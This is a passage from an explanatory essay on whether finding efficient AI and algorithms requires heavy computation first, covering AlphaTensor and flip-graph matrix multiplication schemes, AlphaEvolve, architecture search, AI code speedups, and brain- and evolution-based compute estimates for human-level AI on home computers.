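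For most of the interesting sizes, the player can choose from more than a trillion moves at each turn. The team's program, AlphaTensor, learns from its own games, as AlphaZero does. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search explores them. The team also trained it on 5 million problems that they made backwards, by choosing random patterns and adding them up.

AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 0 and 1 are the only numbers and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it found more than 14,000 new schemes with 49 multiplications but none with fewer. It did reduce the number for some other sizes in ordinary arithmetic, for example from 80 to 76 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix.

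Training took a week on 64 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, while 1,600 copies of the program played games on newer TPU v4 chips. If the 64 cores ran at a quarter of their peak speed, they performed about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take a gaming PC that sustains 10¹³ FLOP/s about two years. The games probably took far more computation. If each copy had its own chip, the week of play would take the PC about 200 years. The published results also come from several such runs.

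One of AlphaTensor's discoveries would have been easy to make without a heavy computer search. In a skew-symmetric matrix, entries in mirrored positions are each other's negatives. AlphaTensor found ways to multiply such a matrix by a list of n numbers for n from 3 to 6. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern and proved that (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications are enough for any n, whereas earlier methods took about n². Most of that saving follows from school algebra. If a and −a are in mirrored positions and must be multiplied by y and x, the method can calculate a(x + y) once, use it in both rows, and correct each row with one further multiplication at the end. That takes n(n + 1)/2 multiplications, only one more than the formula based on AlphaTensor's results (55 rather than 54 for n = 10). Nobody seems to have published this shortcut earlier, so the search may have helped mainly by drawing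 attention to it.

### Random walks on an ordinary computer

The month AlphaTensor's results appeared, two mathematicians in Linz announced that they could match some of them and improve on others. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, start from a correct scheme, usually the schoolbook method, and make random changes that keep it correct.

The basic change is called a flip. Suppose a scheme adds the product a × b to one group of entries, P, and the product a × b′ to another, Q. The first product can become a × (b + b′) if the scheme also subtracts a × b′ from P. This still takes two multiplications and gives the same answer. After many flips, the scheme may contain the same product twice, once for P and once for Q, so one of the multiplications can be removed. The flip graph is the network of all schemes connected by these steps.

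A program for this search is short, needs almost no memory and takes 100 million steps within minutes. For 3×3 matrices, more than 95% of walks reached 23 multiplications, the number in Laderman's algorithm, within 10 million steps. If 100 million steps take five minutes, a walk of 10 million takes half a minute. A 486 from 1994 is about 500 times slower than a modern core at chess, and at that ratio the same walk would take about four hours.

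Larger matrices take longer. In each round, Kauers and Moosbauer collected 20,000 schemes with one fewer multiplication as starting points for the next round, limiting each walk to a million steps. For 4×4 matrices, getting from 64 multiplications to 47 takes 17 rounds. If each scheme took one full walk, the search would take about 12 days on a single modern core and about 16 years on the 486. Failed walks would add to that, but the search should still require thousands of times fewer operations than AlphaTensor's training.

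| Matrices | Record before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graphs, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 4×4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 times 4×5 | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×4 times 4×5, modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 5×5 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| 5×5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |

### Did the cheap search need the expensive one?

Heavy computation did come first for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2. When the random walks started from the schoolbook method, they got no further than 97 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer then started from AlphaTensor's scheme with 96 and found one with 95 within seconds. Those seconds understate the computation behind the result, because AlphaTensor's scheme had taken a week to produce on Google's chips.

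The scheme with 47 multiplications is a less clear case. The walks started from the schoolbook method and used nothing from AlphaTensor, so the computation was independent. But someone has to choose a target and decide how long to keep searching. After fifty years without progress, a sensible person might have stopped at 49, while anyone who had heard about the 47 had a good reason to continue.

The strongest evidence for the low-computation method is the scheme with 60 multiplications for a 4×4 matrix times a 4×5 matrix. AlphaTensor had reached only 63, so Kauers and Moosbauer had no earlier result showing that 60 was possible, and they reached it starting from the schoolbook method. The same is true of their scheme with 97 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic. AlphaTensor may still have encouraged them by showing that the old records could be beaten. They had their own reason for working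 modulo 2, which is that more products share a factor there, so more flips are available.

The method could have been invented without a large computer. Someone could have written the program in the 1990s and run it for a few weeks on a few hundred home computers. Researchers are now using better hardware, and *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026) describes a version for graphics processors.

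### AlphaEvolve and the 48th multiplication

In 2025 Google DeepMind returned to the problem with AlphaEvolve, which searches for a program that finds schemes, instead of searching for schemes directly. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop in which two of Google's language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, propose changes to a program. The system runs each new version, scores it, and stores the good ones as examples for later proposals. For matrix multiplication, people supplied a standard program that starts with random numbers and adjusts them until their patterns nearly add up to the right table. The changes that led to better schemes took 15 successive steps and included adding random noise and penalising numbers far from a whole or half number.

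According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix multiplication sizes and improved it for 14. It found a scheme for 4×4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications and uses complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1). It matched the existing record of 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices.

Novikov and colleagues write that thousands of proposals from the language models are enough, whereas an earlier system with smaller models used millions. They consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on testing each new program. A thousand full tests of that length would take one processor 11 years, though the system drops weak programs after a short trial. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a later project on very large matrices, in which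 each program ran for about five hours on one graphics processor. Training Gemini, which had to happen first, took far more computation than any of this, though Google would have trained it anyway.

Someone else had probably found a scheme with 48 multiplications before AlphaEvolve did. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention an earlier announcement of a similar result. But AlphaEvolve's scheme proved more useful. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so a scheme that needs complex numbers is inefficient for ordinary matrices. Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's scheme into one that uses only fractions. They cite other work reporting that the earlier scheme has no such version. Their contribution was mainly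 algebra, but they needed AlphaEvolve's scheme to apply it to.

For single numbers, 48 multiplications are not new at all. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd pointed out that

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The last two products depend on only one row or one column, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them. A 4×4 product then takes 32 multiplications for the 16 entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, or 48 in total. The identity assumes that xy = yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so the method does not work on blocks. A programmer writing 3D graphics, which often use 4×4 matrices, could still have used it on an early home computer, where multiplication was slow.

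### What the shorter schemes save

A 4×4 scheme of this kind consists of about 2,300 coefficients, most of them 0, 1 or −1. They fit on a few pages but are far too many to guess. A scheme is correct if it satisfies 4,096 equations, which a 1990s home computer could test in less than a second. Almost all the computation goes into finding the scheme, whereas a chess patch takes thousands of games to confirm.

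The saving is small, though. The first version of the scheme with fractions required 315 additions and other simple operations besides its 48 multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the 315 to 204. Winograd's improved version of Strassen's method takes 49 multiplications and 165 additions. A program that applies the new scheme once to large blocks therefore saves at most one multiplication in 49, or 2%, but does more additions.

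AlphaTensor's team also searched for schemes that run fast on a particular device, rewarding the program for short measured running times on an Nvidia V100 or a Google TPU. For matrices with 8,192 rows, it found schemes that ran faster than Strassen's method on both devices, though they used no fewer multiplications. Schemes tuned for one device did not do as well on the other, so someone who wanted the full benefit on a home computer would probably have to repeat the search for that computer.

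### Searching for network designs

People have also used heavy computation to search for neural network designs. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had a program propose designs for image-recognition networks, train each one and learn from the scores. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors. A year later, a method called ENAS did this kind of search in less than a day on one gaming graphics card. It trains a single large network that contains all the candidate designs, so they can share parameters instead of each starting from scratch.

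Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, then tested whether clever searching helped at all. They drew designs at random, trained them briefly and kept training only the most promising. This method did at least as well as ENAS on a standard image test and a standard language test. Random search with shared parameters did better still, and on the language test it beat every earlier architecture search.

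If random draws do this well, much of the quality must come from the list of building blocks that people let the search combine, and from how they train the result. The 800 processors therefore seem unnecessary for finding a good network, although the later researchers took their lists from the projects that used heavy computation, which had shown which building blocks were worth including. Random search also requires substantial computation, since it still has to train many networks.

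### Language models that speed up code

Language models can also make existing software more efficient. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made one important part of the code that trains Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, that part took up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power.

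Anthropic has published much larger numbers for a narrower task, a test it repeats with every model it releases (*When AI builds itself*, 2026). The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, times a run and tries again.

| Who did the task | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Skilled human researcher, 4 to 8 hours | 4-fold |
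| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3-fold |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52-fold |

Anthropic reported these figures for its own products. It warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The NanoGPT contest supports that warning, since the largest gains came early and the two AI programs that began near the record gained only 2%. The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative because both started from the same code.

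A 52-fold speed-up would matter a great deal to someone with a gaming PC, because a program that took most of a year would finish in a week. But such a gain may not require heavy computation. The improved code is ordinary code that a person could write, and a skilled person can make the code four times faster within a day. Anthropic gives no figure for how much faster the same person could make it in a month. For any speed-up that people could also achieve, the computation behind Claude only saves working time.

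Anthropic also ran an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, their method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

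The evidence is weaker for everyday work. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites research by METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

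In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research. This is compatible with the 52-fold result because that speedup applies to only one part of research, just as a 23% faster component shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and decide which results to trust. Anthropic had already found that once Claude wrote most of the code, engineers could not review it fast enough.

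## Evolution as the computation behind the human brain

A human brain runs on a limited amount of computation, but evolution produced it through a far longer search than any that AlphaEvolve or Fishtest has carried out. Somebody might write a human-level program for a modest machine by thought alone, but only if engineers can skip most of that search.

### How much the brain computes

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

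He gives most weight to a count of the signals between neurons, which he explains in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. A neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Simple models of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron take 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling how each of the 10¹¹ neurons decides whether to fire takes 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range.

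A gaming PC that sustains 10¹³ FLOP/s would match the bottom of this range. Reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 100 such PCs, and reaching the top would take 10,000. A 1990s home computer that managed 10 million FLOP/s is a million times slower than even the lowest figure.

Carlsmith compares his method to studying an old steel bridge to learn how many bricks a new one would need. That number may be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. One programmer's exact imitation of its hardware struggled to run at full speed on a 3,000 MHz PC, while rougher imitations had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes thinks imitating neurons is similarly wasteful, and regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as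 a very conservative upper bound.

Others think the brain does much more computation. In *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, Byrnes discusses Tim Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Dettmers considers too low. Studies of the retina don't settle the matter, because scaling up from different models of what the retina computes gives anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

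### One lifetime and all of evolution

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Two of its starting points are the computation in one human lifetime of learning and in all of evolution.

For a lifetime, she multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, the 32 years it takes a person to become fully productive. For evolution, she started from the first animals with neurons, which lived roughly 600 million years ago. She assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brain as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

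10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| | One lifetime | All of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10⁹ seconds | 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Brains at any one time | 1 | 10²¹ |
| FLOP/s per brain | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ |
| Total FLOP | 10²⁴ | 10⁴¹ |
| Time on one gaming PC | 3,200 years | 3 × 10²⁰ years |

A newborn's brain already contains whatever evolution discovered about how to learn. Someone who could write that learning method down would need only a lifetime's worth of computation to train it. If heavy computation had to come first, because they had to search for the method as evolution did, they would need 10¹⁷ times as much, which is the gap between the two totals.

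AI companies passed the lifetime figure years ago. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computation, and training GPT-4o took 10 to 50 times as much. But people learn from far less experience than AI programs. By Cotra's estimate, the language model GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Byrnes adds that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work, compared with an estimate of several hundred million for the corresponding ratio in AI.

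### Did evolution need that much?

The case for heavy computation rests on the claims that evolution needed about 10⁴¹ FLOP of search to produce a brain that learns as well as ours, and that researchers have no route that is much shorter. If both are true, somebody has to do an enormous amount of computation before any machine, large or small, can reach human level. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculate that matching evolution's total would take more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law.

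The 10⁴¹ figure is an estimate of the computation evolution used, which may be much more than it needed. Cotra points out that food and living space determined how many animals there were, so populations were probably far too large for an efficient search. Most of the animals in her total were also not our ancestors. For most of the past 500 million years, our ancestors were fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals, which were much rarer than worms. Counting the worms is still defensible, because the computation used in a search includes its failed branches.

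Other critics think the figure is too low because it covers only nervous systems. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that repeating evolution would also require simulating an environment. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* estimates the computation his examples would need. Running a world like the video game Minecraft's for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a simulation as detailed as an atmospheric model would take at least 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹. One blogger estimates 10⁶⁰ for simulating every atom, but nobody has shown that intelligence needs an environment simulated in that much detail to evolve.

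Ege Erdil estimated the total computation from the energy that the Earth receives from the sun. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the energy available limits the computation possible. After adjusting for energy used for other things and for the inefficiency of living things, Erdil arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain and the human body instead of the physical minimum, and got upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These are close to Cotra's figure, though they leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment.

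### Was evolution lucky?

Evolution may also have been unlikely to produce intelligent life on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely it arises elsewhere. Suppose it evolves on one suitable planet in a million. Every observer lives on one of the successful planets and sees a search that took 10⁴¹ FLOP and worked. But someone who repeated the search blindly would need a million attempts on average to succeed once, and those attempts would use 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

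Erdil thinks a correction for this effect would probably be at most a factor of a million. He also argues, as Ahuja and Schmidt report, that it might be unnecessary. In a model by Robin Hanson, life has to get through several very unlikely steps, which tend to be evenly spaced in time on planets where it succeeds. On Earth, the last step would have happened about 300 million years ago. Erdil argues that the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the past 10 million years, too recently to be one of those steps.

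Other intelligent animals are useful evidence of how much luck the evolution of intelligence required, because we would exist even if they had never evolved. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all clever, and their last shared ancestor was a simple worm-like animal. So getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's intelligence probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Such luck may still have been needed to produce the nervous system that all these animals inherited, or to get from their level of intelligence to ours.

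Engineers can skip evolution's unlikely step if it was the origin of life or of complex cells, because a computer program needs no cells. If the unlikely step was a way of organising a brain, they have to find that too, and finding it by blind search may take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### Is there a shorter route?

Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, whether or not they were more intelligent, and a slightly cleverer animal could still die young by accident. It also kept only changes that were useful at the time, so a better design could not evolve if it first required a worse brain. Carlsmith lists other limits on the brain, including its size, its energy use, its slow and unreliable parts, and the impossibility of starting from scratch.

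Engineers have none of these restrictions. They can test for the ability they want, under conditions they control. They can reason about a design before building it and combine ideas from unrelated programs. They also learn far more from each trial, because backpropagation corrects every parameter in a network, whereas an animal's life yields little more than the number of its surviving offspring.

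AlphaStar is evidence that such advantages save a lot of computation. Cotra estimates that its training took about 10²³ FLOP. By her figures, all animals together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. But StarCraft is a narrow task, so AlphaStar does not show that engineers can save as much computation in finding a learning method as general as a child's.

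Language models are more general, but they complicate the comparison because they learn from text that people wrote. This resembles distillation, with human brains as the teachers. On a strict accounting, every language model's development compute then includes evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP, just as the development compute of R1's students includes R1's training. The success of language models is therefore poor evidence that evolution's search was never needed, but better evidence that engineers needn't repeat it, since they can learn from its results. They can also study the brain, and they know from its existence that human-level intelligence is possible, as KataGo's developer knew from AlphaZero that his approach could work.

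Jennifer Lin, one of the critics whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, points out that evolution searched a much wider range of designs than AI researchers do, including brains with elaborate feedback loops and brains whose structure changes during life. The shorter route would therefore fail, however efficient its search, if the researchers' list of building blocks left out something essential. Lin can imagine the missing breakthroughs taking much more than 30 years.

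### What fits in a genome

A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to store a letter and 750 megabytes to store them all, the same size as the smallest of R1's students. The brain has more than 10,000 synapses for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't list the brain's connections one by one. It must contain rules for growing a brain that then learns most of the details.

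Adults seem to store far more information than they inherit. Byrnes first estimated that an adult's brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or 100 bits retained every second for 25 years. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books.

The inherited design could be much smaller than 750 megabytes, because only part of the genome concerns the brain. If that part were 1%, it would be about as long as 3,000 pages of text, an amount that a team of programmers can write.

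But a short design can still be very hard to find. A sequence of only 100 genetic letters has about 10⁶⁰ possible versions. The schemes for multiplying matrices fill just a few pages, yet AlphaTensor needed a week on Google's chips to find its best ones. Genome size is a poor guide to ability, since mice have genomes of essentially the same size as ours.

Cotra doubts that researchers could train a network that has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes (750 million) but uses as much computation per second as a brain. Such a network would have to use each parameter millions of times per second, whereas ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter at each step. If researchers knew how to get good results from such compact designs, they would probably already be using them, because doing so would save a great deal of training compute.

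### Do biological figures say anything about machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should discard estimates of this kind. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he argues that AI advances through new paradigms, and that the first human-level program will probably look like nothing researchers have today. If so, researchers can't infer how much computation it needs from the brain's computation or the efficiency of current methods. Ahuja and Schmidt illustrate the argument with alpha-beta search, which would not have matched AlphaGo at Go even on a gigantic computer. They also repeat a comparison by the writer Scott Alexander, who imagines a Victorian scientist predicting the date of the first spaceship from the growth in the size of ships.

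Chess supports Yudkowsky on run-time compute. Carlsmith's central estimate is that Kasparov's brain performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 486 from 1994, which performed about 70 million instructions per second, could have played at his level with Stockfish 8. Nobody could have guessed from biology that the two figures would differ by a factor of more than 10 million. Recognising pictures is similar. Carlsmith calculates that a network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to sort pictures as fast as people can, while the visual cortex contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. But Kasparov's brain and the visual cortex both do much more than these tasks.

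Defenders of the estimates reply that biology still bounds the range. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so engineers who have some should need no more computation than evolution used. Some defenders also think programs that use less computation than an insect's brain are unlikely to reach human level. Shulman adds that new paradigms tend to follow soon after the hardware that makes them useful, as Ahuja and Schmidt report. If so, the growth of computing power would still be of some use as a guide despite paradigm shifts.

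Cotra spread her probabilities over six estimates, all assuming the methods of 2020. Three assume a network about the size of a brain and differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance.

| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
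| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers requirements larger than all of these. The first median is well above 10²⁴ because she expected engineers' programs to learn less efficiently than a child does, and because companies could already afford smaller amounts of computation but had not built such a program.

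The reply works against very high estimates, unless evolution was extremely lucky, but it does little to narrow the rest of the range. *Bio Anchors*, a review of the dispute, reports that even Yudkowsky places the best comparison for training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, a range of 17 orders of magnitude. Training could also take less computation than the lower end of that range, because engineers might find a method that learns more efficiently than a brain.

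### Simple learning method or intricate tuning?

The answer within that range depends largely on how complicated the brain's inherited learning method is. Byrnes describes a school of thought in which evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, as if it had trained a learning algorithm on millions of lifetimes instead of one. If so, programmers would have to reproduce all that tuning. Cotra mentions that babies may be born with a sense of what faces look like, how language is structured and how objects behave. She thinks researchers might need some trial and error to build these into a program, or the program might need extra training to catch up.

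Byrnes mostly rejects this view. He accepts that evolution tuned some things, such as the brain's overall layout and the settings of its learning rules, but he thinks a small team of programmers could recover them by trial and error. This is part of why he gives a 75% chance that a single 2023 gaming PC could run a human-level program.

His disagreement with the other school is hard to settle because nobody has yet written down the learning method. The history of neural networks gives him some support. Convolution, dropout and residual connections each take only a few lines to describe, and the published experiments behind the Transformer would run on a gaming PC in just 46 days. But researchers found these methods for particular tasks, and none of them learns from as little experience as a child does.

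Trial and error also counts as development compute, and full-length trials would use a lot of it. At Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a 20-year childhood takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand such trials would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the highest estimate for training GPT-4o. Even a million would take only 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over a trillion times less than evolution's total. But the gaming PC would need 200 years for a single trial, so a small team without a data centre could succeed only if much shorter trials, perhaps of the first few weeks of learning, were enough to tell a good design from a bad one.

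## What the answer changes in forecasts of a human-level modest machine

A forecast of human-level AI on a home computer can refer to three different dates: when shops start selling a computer fast enough to run such a program, when somebody works out how to write the program for it, and when the first human-level system appears, possibly on another machine such as a data centre. The first date may come long before the second. People will have human-level home computers only once both have passed.

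Whether heavy computation has to come first mainly affects the order of events. If it does, the first human-level system will probably appear in a data centre, and a version for home computers will follow after more work. If it doesn't, somebody might write the program at home, and the first human-level system could run on an ordinary PC. The answer doesn't affect how fast a computer must be to run the program, because a program's hardware requirements don't depend on how it was found.

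### The 286 and the home computer of 1995

In a 2022 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human intelligence and speed for a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He also said he would not be surprised if human programmers' ingenuity "asymptoted out at AGI on a home computer from 1995", but he did not know whether they would need a hundred years or a thousand to get fairly close to that limit.

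Both claims are about the hardware, not how much computation it would take to find the program. A superintelligence would presumably itself have taken a lot of computation to create, and a thousand years leaves time for many experiments on large machines. One can therefore accept both claims and still think that heavy computation has to come first.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes writes that he knows of no written argument for either claim. One objection to the 286 is that it is too slow to process video. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second contains about 9 million pixels per second, and a few operations on each would exceed the 286's roughly 12 million clock cycles per second. But a program could use smaller pictures, or none, so the objection applies more to matching human eyesight than to matching human thought.

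Byrnes's own objection is harder to answer. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that the world is too complicated for enough knowledge about it to fit in that space. His upper limit for what an adult has learned, 100 gigabytes, is about 6,000 times as much. The processor is also too slow to work out missing knowledge again each time it is needed. A typical home computer of 1995 also had at most 16 megabytes of memory, though its hard disk held much more.

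*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests that Yudkowsky's 1995 computer might be a 90 MHz Pentium. It also argues that nobody is likely to create a human-level program by accident on a machine like the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer with 8 megabytes of memory and 160 million FLOP/s. Almost any programmer has had access to that much computing power since the late 1990s, and no such program has appeared. This is good evidence that the program would be hard to find, but it does little to show that one is impossible. Yudkowsky's figure of a hundred to a thousand years already allows for a long search.

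### One gaming PC

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, can run a human-level program at human speed. By human level he means as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives 85% for a gaming PC of 2033 running the program at at least a fifth of human speed. Both figures apply three years after the method for building such a program becomes widely known, to allow programmers time to make it efficient. He does not say when anyone will discover the method.

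The card's peak speed is 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to the 10¹⁴ that Byrnes considers a conservative upper bound. Its memory is a bigger problem. One commenter objects that the card reads only 10¹² bytes per second, whereas a program with as many connections as the brain would have to read about 10¹⁴, which would take 100 cards. Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than it has synapses and uses only a small part of it at any moment. If a person's knowledge takes up 10 gigabytes, his first estimate, the card could read all of it 100 times per second. At his later limit of 100 gigabytes, it could do so only ten times per second, and the information wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. He kept his 75% because he had already allowed for errors of this size. The 75% seems generous if the true figure is near 100 gigabytes.

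His biggest worry is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with scale. The resulting program might reach human level but need a thousand times more computation than he expects.

Byrnes assumes that development needs little computation. He finds it plausible that a start-up or a university group will discover the method, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. Such a group might then bring the program to human level on the machines it already has. The title of his June 2025 post, "Brain in a box in a basement", describes this scenario well.

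The scenario also requires training to take little computation. If a program learned as efficiently as a child, raising it to the level of a 20-year-old would take 20 years on one suitable gaming PC, or a year on 20 of them if they could share the work perfectly. If training instead took several hundred million times as much computation as a year of use, as estimated for AI, the computers needed would not fit in a basement. Byrnes admits that he has no good explanation for the difference. A small group could therefore avoid heavy computation only if small experiments led it to a much more efficient way of learning.

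### Cheap hardware in the 2020s

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) argued instead that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS (million instructions per second) in the late 1980s, the good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-designed detectors. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

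Moravec focused on the machine an individual researcher could use. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became much cheaper, and researchers bought more of them instead of faster ones. He estimated that a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS available throughout those thirty years.

He based his estimate of the computing power human intelligence needs on the retina. A robot vision program takes about 1,000 MIPS to do the retina's work, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He extrapolated the price of computers and expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach this speed in the 2020s. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, the RTX 4090 comes close, so his hardware forecast was roughly right.

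He predicted less accurately how people would use large machines. In 1998 the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of his figure, but he thought nobody would use such an expensive machine to imitate one person. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on computation, which makes it much more likely that the first human-level system will appear in a data centre.

But Moravec did expect heavy computation during training. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would process large sets of examples and condense the results into efficient programs for many cheap robots. In a year, such a computer would execute about 3 × 10²⁴ instructions, similar to the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek's R1.

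### How long a 3,000-fold reduction takes

In January 2023, the median estimate from 108 users of the forecasting site Metaculus was that a human-level program would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run five years after one was first demonstrated. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴. If the forecasters were right, how long would programmers take to reduce the requirement to his figure?

If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, a 3,000-fold reduction takes ln 3,000 / ln g years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a threefold annual improvement for language models in general, and notes that the training computation needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. For small language models, a round figure of 100-fold over 11 years implies an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year. The table adds two rates from the chess experiments. Its last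 column assumes that the owner buys a new PC every year for the same money, and that each is 1.3 times as fast as the last.

| Source of the rate | What became cheaper | Improvement per year | Years on the same PC | Years with a new PC annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the chess champion program of 1995 (50-fold in 20 years) | running | 1.2-fold | 41 | 17 |
| Small language models (100-fold in 11 years) | training | 1.5-fold | 19 | 12 |
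| Stockfish, 2008 to 2025 (6,000-fold in 17 years) | running | 1.7-fold | 16 | 10 |
| Reaching GPT-2's loss (700-fold in 7 years) | training | 2.5-fold | 9 | 7 |
| Language models in general | training | 3-fold | 7 | 6 |

The rates for language models measure savings in training compute, whereas the Metaculus question concerns run-time compute. The two can move in opposite directions. Reasoning models such as those distilled from R1 save training compute by using more at run time. The chess rates do measure run-time compute, but chess is a narrow task.

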